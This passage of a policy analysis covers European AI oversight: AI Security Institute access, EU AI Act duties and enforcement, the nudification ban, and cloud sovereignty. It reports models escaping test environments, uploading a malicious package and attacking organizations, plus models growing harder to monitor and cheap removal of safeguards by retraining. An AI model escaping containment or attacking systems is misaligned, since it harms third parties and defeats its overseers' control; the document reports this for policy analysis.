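The arrangement depends on goodwill because the institute has no legal power to make companies share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, although it gave comparable US organizations access, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no public explanation. The British government responded that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety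 testing body*.

A likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models, adding that the developers are American and that Washington had handled every new frontier model this way (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That last claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless US agencies had finished testing Astra first.

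On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Companies may again share models with the institute early without angering the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but they don't have to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by September 1.

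British and American observers drew different lessons. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any UK strategy that relies on the UK's AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious," because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, saw a loss for safety, since the UK institute has more overall capacity than its US counterpart, CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

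The October reversal counts slightly against McBride's forecast, but the ease with which Washington cut off and restored access supports his broader point. Newton-Rex's remedy would give the institute a legal right to obtain models, but a US company could then face a British law requiring it to hand over a model and a White House request not to. The company might respond by launching later in Britain.

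Continental governments also have a stake in the institute's access because they rely on its published results and may not be able to rely on published results from the US. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that CAISI would keep evaluating models internally but that its ability to publish its findings was in doubt. The framework for US reviews is also secret, so a European agency that hears a model has passed can't look up what the reviewers tested.

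| Route | What Europeans can check | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the public version | How often it refuses, in their own languages and on their own tasks | What it could do if the safeguards failed |
| Reading other testers' results | Whatever the testers publish | Whether the results hold for newer versions |
| Restricted access for defense, as at ENISA | Whether the model finds flaws in European systems | The abilities of newer versions; possibly how the model behaves as an attacker |
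| Testing before release, as in the UK | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, while the developer can still act | Whether the developer fixes the problems before launch |
| No access | Nothing directly | Everything the company says about the model |

### Models that nobody outside the company can use

A company can also keep a model for internal use only. That would benefit Europeans too by keeping the model away from criminals who might buy access. But it would leave European testers with little basis for requesting to test it, because their access so far has been tied to a launch. ENISA joined a program for selected customers, and the UK institute tests models that are about to come out. An unreleased model could still affect people in Europe. The Next Web reported that in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in September, Mythos 5 got out of a misconfigured test and uploaded a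 malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository.

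## What the EU AI Act requires of foreign providers

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents, open the model to testing, or take it off the European market. ENISA, by contrast, had to rely on the developer's goodwill with Mythos 5. The Act applies to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, confirms that this includes companies established outside the EU.

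Most of the duties enforced through these powers concern how a company assesses and manages risk, and only a few determine what a model may do for its users.

### The duties in Articles 51 to 55

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give the AI Office this documentation on request. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies and public bodies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the duties to document the model and explain it to those who build on it, unless the model poses systemic risk.

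The duty to inform those who build on a model helps public bodies most. If the Commission counts as the provider of GPT@EC, OpenAI must give it that information. The Commission can use this to predict what a model will refuse, but Article 53 gives it no right to have a refusal changed.

Under Article 54, a provider established outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. The representative keeps a copy of the documentation, responds to the AI Office, and must end the arrangement if it believes the provider is breaking the Act. This gives the authorities a legal contact in Europe, though the engineers and the model usually stay in the United States.

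Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an annotated copy of the law, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their possible harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, based on test results, the number of users or access to tools.

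Computing power is easy to measure before a model's release, but it indicates little about how the model will behave. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fall on the same side of the AI Act's computing-power threshold, although their safety limits are very different.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including by trying to break their safeguards, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft and attack. The article does not list requests that a model must refuse or specify how often a safeguard may fail.

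These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. These include GPT-4o, the only model on the European Ombudsman's list.

### The Code of Practice, and who decides how much risk is acceptable

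The Code of Practice explains in practical terms how to follow these short articles. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Under Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, a company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance." Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to be meeting the content of the code's three chapters in some other way. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen the requests but also sells help with them.

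Signing the Code carries less legal weight than companies sometimes suggest. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package. The regulation's recitals describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption that a signatory complies with the law. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal implementing act.

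By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, as had Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The main Chinese developers were not among the first signatories. Meta's refusal affects European institutions directly, because the European Parliament plans to run Llama on its own systems.

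Suppose a signatory is preparing a new model with strong hacking abilities. Under the safety and security chapter, it first writes a framework that defines levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards for each. It then tests the model, allows a margin for error, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the company may not go ahead. Otherwise, it explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office and can release the model without waiting for approval.

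For the most part, the EU prescribes the procedure and the company chooses how much risk to accept, within limits. The Code names the dangers that every signatory has to examine, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Commission can also conclude after a release that the company accepted too much risk, and require changes.

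There is a decent case for letting companies set their own safety limits, because they know their models best and a limit written into law in 2024 would not have been useful for Mythos. But companies also earn money from releasing their models. If competitors launch first, a company will be tempted to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and the AI Office will mostly be reading the company's own account of its tests.

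These requirements all push providers toward caution, and no article of the AI Act gives customers the right to have a model answer their requests. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier after its talks with US agencies, a European programmer whose harmless request it blocked had no grounds for complaint under the Act. Businesses that build on general-purpose models can report breaches of the Act to the AI Office, but excessive refusal isn't a breach.

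### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The Commission's powers over model providers run in sequence from asking questions to imposing fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, describes these powers and the size of the fines. Sorainen (2026), another law firm, reports that on July 20 the Commission adopted detailed procedures for testing models, including access through an API, the interface software uses to reach a model.

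| Power | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Ask for documents and explanations | Several providers in August; OpenAI and Anthropic again in October and November |
| Evaluation | Test a model, itself or through outside experts | None |
| Corrective measures | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
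| Fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The third row shows the EU's nearest equivalent to the US order of June 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may demand that a provider reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern." It may also have a model withdrawn, and the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company first. These rules are published, and a company can challenge the result before the EU's Court of Justice. Under the US order, Anthropic received a private letter and had a few hours to respond.

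The US government and the European Commission can each stop Anthropic from offering a model in Europe, but the Commission cannot make Anthropic offer one.

#### From the first requests to possible investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information." Under the Omnibus rules on AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a false answer. If the term means the same for models, the Commission had not yet compelled anyone to reply.

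The AI Office had more specific questions after two incidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

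The Commission asked more questions in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which cites the news service Rapporteur. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This last question may be the most important, because the Code relies on companies being able to see what their models do.

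On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies' best defense is probably the Act's research exemption, which covers work on a model before it goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* interprets the definition of a general-purpose model the same way. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

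The text of the Act gives the Commission a reasonable answer. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* requires providers to assess risks including those that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly argued that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an agent breaking out and attacking real companies hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which is a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose.

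If the models were already on sale, it's hard to describe the work as pre-market research. If they were prototypes, the companies have the better argument, and if they won, the Act would largely not cover models that a lab keeps for internal use.

#### Checking what companies report

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, the advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. The letter's most useful point is that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

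A company that understated the computing power used to train a model could keep the model out of the systemic-risk class, although the Commission could still add it on other grounds. Understating a dangerous test result would be more serious, because the AI Office might learn of it only after an accident.

Verification requires staff and access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office's safety unit has just over 40. Pour Demain also co-wrote the open letter, so the report and the letter aren't independent, but the staffing gap is large enough to matter even if the estimate is too high. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject, as usual, to the budget.

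Getting access to models may be harder. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that labs are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. A lab that shares an embarrassing result with the UK's AI Security Institute risks bad publicity at worst, but the AI Office could use the same result to support a fine. The paper also points out that the Code asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term. The Commission's legal power to test models is meant to overcome the labs' reluctance, but the Commission has not yet used it.

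### The ban on "nudification" apps

On December 2, 2026, the EU began to enforce a mandatory limit on what AI systems may produce, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and all child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum percentage for breaching the duties on models.

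A provider breaks the ban if its system exists to make such material. It also breaks the ban if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably. The second rule covers general image generators whose makers never intended this use. Deployers are liable only if they use a system to make such material, so a ministry whose image tool produces such a picture by accident has not broken the ban.

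The recitals list measures that a provider could take, including refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and abuse detection. Anthropic uses much the same layers against cyberattacks, but under the Act a legislature has decided what the model must not do, and the company chooses only the means. Some room for judgment remains, because the safeguards have to match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, and nobody has yet put a number on "sufficiently."

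The EU acted because its existing law dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through privacy and transparency rules. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the amendment, told Euronews that the Omnibus was an opportunity to address this. The need had become clear with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images spread there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban was in force by late July and applied from December, so the EU can write a behavioral limit within a year when it wants to.

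The AI Office enforces the ban for Grok on X, because it supervises systems from the same company as the underlying model and systems built into very large platforms. National authorities handle most other apps, including the small "nudify" services that run on someone else's model. Enforcement against these apps will vary with how well each country staffs its authority.

The EU probably won't adopt many more limits like its ban on generating non-consensual intimate images. The prohibited output is easy to describe, and the law can list nearly all its legitimate uses as exceptions, such as medical imaging or material made with consent. The United States also punishes the publication of non-consensual intimate images, so a company that applies the European rule worldwide is unlikely to conflict with the FTC's warnings about importing foreign censorship. A ban on answering requests to find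 software flaws, however, would stop ENISA's work along with the attackers'.

Even this ban doesn't oblige providers to let their models help the authorities. EU law allows police to generate or manipulate child abuse material when national law permits it for an investigation, and allows testers to check whether safeguards work. A police force that needs a US model for such work has to persuade the provider to lift the model's refusals.

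The transparency rules also directly regulate how AI systems behave, though more mildly. Since August 2, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content has had to carry marks that software can detect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generative systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks.

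### Military and national security uses

The Act exempts military, defense and national security systems only if they are used exclusively for those purposes. If a defense ministry shares its analysis tool with the police for ordinary criminal cases, the Act applies to the police use.

The Act's exclusion for military and national security use applies to AI systems. Claude is a general-purpose model sold on the open market, so Anthropic's duties under Articles 53 and 55 continue even if a ministry uses it for defence. A version built only for national security customers, like Claude Gov, could well fall outside the Act. The Act places no equivalent of the two limits that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon on a European army. Other law, such as the law of armed conflict and national constitutions, still applies, but the AI Office has no authority over the army's use.

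### The postponed rules for public bodies

The strictest rules on how public bodies use AI were due in August 2026. They cover uses the Act classifies as high-risk, including recruitment, exam grading, decisions on benefits, policing and border control. Deployers will have to keep a trained person in charge of the system, store its logs and, in many public services, assess the effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Omnibus postponed these rules to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said they did so because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

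If a high-risk system intended for public authorities is in service before the new date and its design doesn't change significantly, its provider and the authorities using it have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

Accenture is reportedly building a recruitment tool for EPSO, and the Act treats systems that score and rank job applicants as high-risk. If EPSO starts using the tool before December 2027, the full set of duties may not apply to it until 2030, and by then it could have assessed several rounds of candidates. Data protection law and the existing bans, such as the one on social scoring, apply in the meantime. The Commission is also drafting a template for fundamental rights assessments, which EPSO could use voluntarily. The draft is open for comment until January 15, 2027.

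The delayed rules are the part of the Act that requires a public body to decide for itself what an AI system may be used for and who can overrule it. Until they apply, a public body that doesn't want to make those decisions can leave them to the vendor's defaults.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, not the AI Office, enforces the Act's rules for the AI systems that EU institutions use. It therefore oversees the Commission's GPT@EC, which its own investigators work with.

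### When a government that changes a model becomes its provider

A ministry that retrains an open-weight model almost certainly won't take on the duties of a provider such as Meta or Mistral. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most developers can therefore build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

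Changing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train the model. Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained Llama models with fewer than 35,000 examples. At a generous 500 tokens each, that is 17.5 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. Computing power grows roughly in line with the amount of text, so one pass through the examples would use about 1/300,000 of what the guidelines require, and 20 passes would use about 1/15,000.

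The Commission's test for when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider measures the effort involved, not the effect. Someone could remove every safeguard from an open-weight model for a few hundred euros without the Commission treating them as its provider. This is convenient for a ministry that wants a model to help with security audits, but it is a weakness in a law about systemic risk. Counting any change to safeguards would burden thousands of harmless projects, so the Commission's rule is defensible as long as downloadable models are not too dangerous.

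The ministry still becomes the provider of a chatbot if it builds one on Llama and runs it under its own name, even if it doesn't retrain the model. Its duties are light for an office assistant, but from December 2027 they will be heavy for a tool that decides who gets a benefit. For such a tool, the ministry will also need technical information from the original supplier.

If someone else turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25 as amended requires the company to supply documentation, describe known failures and give technical access for testing. The company is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed in that way. A US vendor can therefore avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms, so a ministry should check for one before it signs. The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers,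 which gives the ministry some leverage in negotiations.

### American objections and the European reply

The Trump administration has objected to EU digital rules since it took office. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and regulations that same month, and in August 2025 he also threatened to restrict chip exports. The administration mainly complains that the rules single out American companies. The Commission replies that Europe has a sovereign right to regulate business on its territory, and that its rules treat all companies alike.

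The Commission is right about the text of the AI Act. Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI, and the computing threshold applies regardless of nationality. American companies bear most of the cost, but more because they make most of the models above that threshold than because of any intention to punish them.

The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because a company can follow the whole Code, get no presumption of compliance, and still face a demand from the Commission to restrict its model. Nobody can tell the company in advance how much risk is too much. The US government is in a poor position to make this complaint, though. According to RUSI's analysis, the AI Office's powers rest on a published statute, while the US review of new models uses a classified threshold.

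There's little sign that American pressure has weakened the rules on models. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which bind European companies and public bodies at least as much as US labs. European industry, including Mistral, had lobbied for a delay. According to Lawfare's analysis, the delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Those powers would have been the natural target if the aim had been to please Washington.

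The EU is trying to get other governments to adopt common rules. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels had so far failed to persuade Trump but was renewing its push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Virkkunen is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the UN.

Europe's dependence may restrain the Commission more than American objections do. In June the Commission asked the US government not to discriminate against European users when it cut off Anthropic's models. If the Commission itself withdrew a Claude or GPT model, its staff and the Parliament's archive would probably lose access too. A fine would leave the model available, so it is the more likely penalty if the investigations go ahead.

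## Gaia-X and sovereign clouds

Hosting a US model in a European data center changes where prompts and answers go, and often who can read them. It doesn't change the model's training, so the model refuses the same requests in Europe as in the US. European hosting protects against a cutoff like the one in June only if a complete copy of the model runs on machines that the US supplier can't switch off, and vendors rarely say whether it does.

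Companies sell very different services under the name "sovereign cloud." European governments have spent years trying to write rules to distinguish them, and the first major attempt was Gaia-X.

### Gaia-X and the idea of a federated cloud

Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, presented Gaia-X in October 2019. In June 2020 he launched it with his French counterpart, Bruno Le Maire, and 22 founding companies and organizations, including SAP, Siemens, Orange and the French cloud companies OVHcloud and Scaleway.

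Under the Gaia-X plan, cloud providers would keep their own data centers, describe their services in a common format, and follow common rules on security, data protection and switching providers. A hospital could then rent storage from one company and computing from another, and leave either without rebuilding its systems. Gaia-X would own no servers, although many people had expected a European rival to Amazon's cloud. Gaia-X describes its job as developing specifications, rules and policies, and a way to verify that companies follow them.

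The Brussels-based association that runs Gaia-X also admitted foreign companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Palantir, Alibaba and Huawei. Only companies with European headquarters can hold board seats, but the others can work on the rules.

There was a reasonable case for letting the large non-European cloud companies join Gaia-X. Three of them control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), so a standard that they ignored wouldn't have covered most of what Europeans use. Critics worried that these companies had little to gain from a project meant to loosen their hold on customers. Scaleway left in November 2021, during the association's annual summit in Milan. Its chief executive, Yann Lechelle, argued that the project had lost its way and was reinforcing an unequal market. Other critics complained about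 bureaucracy, and about years of specifications with few services to buy.

EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and the Commission says it has stagnated since. This is weak evidence against Gaia-X, which never had the money or mandate to build a competing cloud, but it does show that common rules alone didn't increase European providers' market share.

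By 2026 Gaia-X had produced mostly tools for checking compliance. In its magazine, Gaia-X (2026) counted more than 600 cloud and edge services in the catalogue of CISPE, a trade association of cloud providers. Only 14, about 2%, met Label Level 3, Gaia-X's strictest label, meant for services under European control. Gaia-X also counted more than 200 use cases, including projects on health data and on charging electric cars with renewable energy. Most are "data spaces," in which organizations share data under agreed rules, and few have much to do with replacing a US cloud.

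Gaia-X checks companies through signed digital documents. A company first gets a certificate from a recognized issuer and enters its registration number, which a Gaia-X service verifies. The company then accepts the terms and signs the package on its own computer. A clearing house, an automated service that checks the package, returns a credential that any other participant can verify. This basic credential proves who the company is and that it accepted the terms, but it is not evidence that the company is beyond the reach of foreign law.

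Defenders of Gaia-X say critics are judging it by a goal it never had. They argue that data sharing fails when companies can't check who they are dealing with, and that the Trust Framework, the rules and software behind Gaia-X's credentials, solves this problem once for everyone. At the end of 2025 Gaia-X released a third version of the framework, called Danube, which automates more of the checks and lets sectors connect their own rulebooks, according to InfoQ's *European Initiative for Data Sovereignty Released a Trust Framework* (2026). The European Commission still supports the project. In its *Looking back at GAIA X Summit 2025* (2025), Thibault Kleiner, a Commission director, called for Europe to "scale up and federate our data spaces."

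Gaia-X's defenders are right about its purpose, and it has had some influence, since the Commission drew on its rules when writing its own sovereignty criteria in 2025. But Gaia-X's current program, "Season 2.0," aims to make data spaces "operational" and "economically viable," a fairly frank admission that many still aren't six years after the launch.

Gaia-X matters little for AI models so far. Its labels describe cloud services and the companies behind them, and none covers what a model will refuse. A group of ministries could probably use the Danube software to automate its own rulebook for models, which might require suppliers to declare who can change the safeguards. The clearing houses would verify the signed declaration, but someone would still have to test the model.

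### What US law can reach in a European data center

The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, is the law European politicians cite most often. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin and refused to give to US prosecutors. The act requires communications and cloud companies subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control," wherever it is stored, if they receive a valid warrant or other legal order. A company can ask a judge to cancel the order in some cases, but the clearest right to do so applies only where the customer's country has signed an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed agreements, while the EU began negotiating one in 2019 and had not concluded it by mid-2025.

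In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data held by Microsoft without the French authorities' consent. He said he could not, and added that it had never happened. Opponents of US clouds have quoted the first half of his answer ever since. He was conceding a legal point that an honest employee of any US cloud company would have had to concede, and his answer isn't evidence that US agencies have read French government files.

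A company that hosts a model can't hand over prompts it never stored. Investigators seeking last month's GPT@EC conversations would therefore get nothing from the cloud companies, but they would get much more from the logs that Amazon keeps for Fable 5.1. Encryption with customer-held keys protects stored files, but a model has to read a prompt unencrypted to answer it, so whoever runs the model could in principle read it too. Chips that keep data encrypted in memory reduce this risk, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American.

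European-owned cloud providers can also face foreign orders for data if they do business abroad. In September 2025 a Canadian court upheld an order requiring OVHcloud to hand over data stored on servers in France, Britain and Australia to the police.

The CLOUD Act gives the US government no power to switch off a service or change a model, but sanctions can stop a service. They bar US companies, including their foreign branches, from providing services to anyone on a government list, wherever the servers are. A subsidiary incorporated in Germany is a separate legal person, and many US sanctions programs don't bind it directly. But its American parent can't help it serve someone on the list, which usually stops the service too.

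The best-known case is the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and named its prosecutor, Karim Khan, as a target. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

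Microsoft's denial concerns the court as a whole and the report concerned one man's account, so the two are compatible. It remains disputed whether Microsoft or the court cut him off. The answer affects how much blame Microsoft deserves, but it matters less to a European administration, because in either case an official in The Hague lost his working email because of US sanctions. If Washington sanctioned a Commission official, Microsoft would have to decide whether that person could keep using GPT@EC. Later in 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company that the German government owns.

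Export controls, which the US used against Anthropic in June, are another risk because they apply to US technology as well as US companies. They may still cover a model that an American lab has copied to a server in Berlin.

### Sovereign cloud designs and the "stop" order

A ministry that uses a US model through a cloud has at least two suppliers, the company behind the cloud software and the lab that trained the model. The US government can order either to stop supplying the ministry. Most sovereign cloud offers were designed with the cloud software company in mind.

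The simplest design is a separate European region that a US company owns and runs. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon's German subsidiaries operate it with staff in the EU and separate billing and login systems. Amazon says it built the region to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and that European staff would have access to a copy of the source code in an emergency. These are serious precautions against a lost connection, but weaker ones against a US order, because the people who would have to defy the order work for Amazon.

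In commitments published in 2025, Microsoft said it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe, as RUSI notes. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if necessary. A lawsuit could help against a slow or doubtful order. But if an order had an immediate deadline and criminal penalties, like the one in June, the service would probably stop before a judge ruled. The backup promise covers only Microsoft's own code, and Microsoft made no such promise about OpenAI's models.

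The June order went to Anthropic, not to a cloud company, so a cloud region built to run in isolation would have helped Fable 5's users only if Anthropic had been unable to withdraw the model from it.

In a second design, a European company owns the data center and runs US software under license. In France, Orange and Capgemini's Bleu offers Microsoft's cloud, and Thales-controlled S3NS offers Google's. France's cybersecurity agency certified S3NS in December 2025 under SecNumCloud, a standard that limits non-European ownership and requires protection against foreign law. The US company never holds the customer's data, so serving it with an order under the CLOUD Act would yield little.

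Delos Cloud, the SAP subsidiary that is to bring OpenAI's models to Germany's public sector, belongs in this group. When OpenAI and SAP announced the service, due to launch in 2026, they didn't say where the models' weights would be or who could remove them. It is therefore unclear whether the service could keep running if Washington told OpenAI to stop providing it.

If German ministries' requests go to servers that OpenAI controls, an American order to cut them off would end the service the same day. If Delos holds a full copy of the model, the model could keep running without updates. That would give ministries months to find a replacement, compared with the few hours Anthropic's customers got. But Delos might not dare to keep the model running, because an American order could also name Delos, and SAP earns a large part of its revenue in the United States.

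A frozen copy also carries a safety risk that advocates of sovereignty seldom mention. If someone found a way around the model's safeguards, as happened with Fable 5, a German operator cut off from the lab would have a known vulnerability and nobody to retrain the model. Keeping the model running is the right decision if Washington's alarm was exaggerated, as it may have been in June. If the alarm was justified, European officials would have to weigh the danger themselves, and so far they would often lack the evidence to do so.

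The third design uses European owners and mostly European or open-source software. OVHcloud, Scaleway and STACKIT, which belongs to the German retail group that owns Lidl, all sell such services. A US order to cut off service can't disable a model that these companies have already downloaded, but their choice of models is narrower because US labs usually don't offer closed models there. The data centers also still depend on American-designed chips, so a US export ban would hurt operators when they needed to expand.

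| Design | Examples | Who holds the data | What happens to a US model after a stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company's own European region | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | A US-owned company in Europe | The lab can withdraw it even if the cloud keeps running |
| European operator with US software | Delos Cloud, Bleu, S3NS | The European operator | A local copy could run on without updates; a model on the lab's servers stops |
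| European operator with European or open-source software | STACKIT, OVHcloud, Scaleway | The European operator | Downloaded open-weight models keep running; closed models are usually not on offer |

None of these designs changes who decides what the model refuses. The ministry can change refusals through retraining only if it downloads an open-weight model, as the earlier comparison of deployment forms showed.

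### The Commission's 2025 sovereignty framework

In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million for sovereign cloud services for the EU institutions. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) defines "sovereign" for the tender through eight objectives. For each objective, the buyer assigns a bidder a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4. SEAL-0 means companies outside the EU have exclusive control, and SEAL-4 means complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies.

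A bidder's overall SEAL level is its lowest level on any objective, so excellent data protection can't make up for a foreign owner. The tender required at least SEAL-2. Bidders that passed then got a score, a weighted average of their points on the eight objectives. Supply chain counts for 20%. Strategic, operational and technology sovereignty count for 15% each, while legal, security, and data and AI sovereignty count for 10% each. Environmental sustainability counts for 5%.

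After completing the tender, the European Commission explained the levels in more detail in its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*. Under this guidance, a SEAL-2 service keeps running if its supplier cuts off the underlying technology, but no longer gets updates or security patches. A European company that runs US software can therefore pass at SEAL-2, and the Commission accepted that when it set the minimum. SEAL-3 requires complete insulation from non-EU law. SEAL-4 adds the protection of international institutions against export controls, apparently in response to events in The Hague.

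Reactions to the European Commission's framework were mostly friendly. According to heise online's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, its test of exposure to foreign authorities is a direct response to the CLOUD Act. Fermigier (2025), in *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal*, found a "striking convergence" with the criteria EuroStack had proposed weeks earlier. EuroStack is an industry initiative that wants European governments to buy European, so its approval was to be expected.

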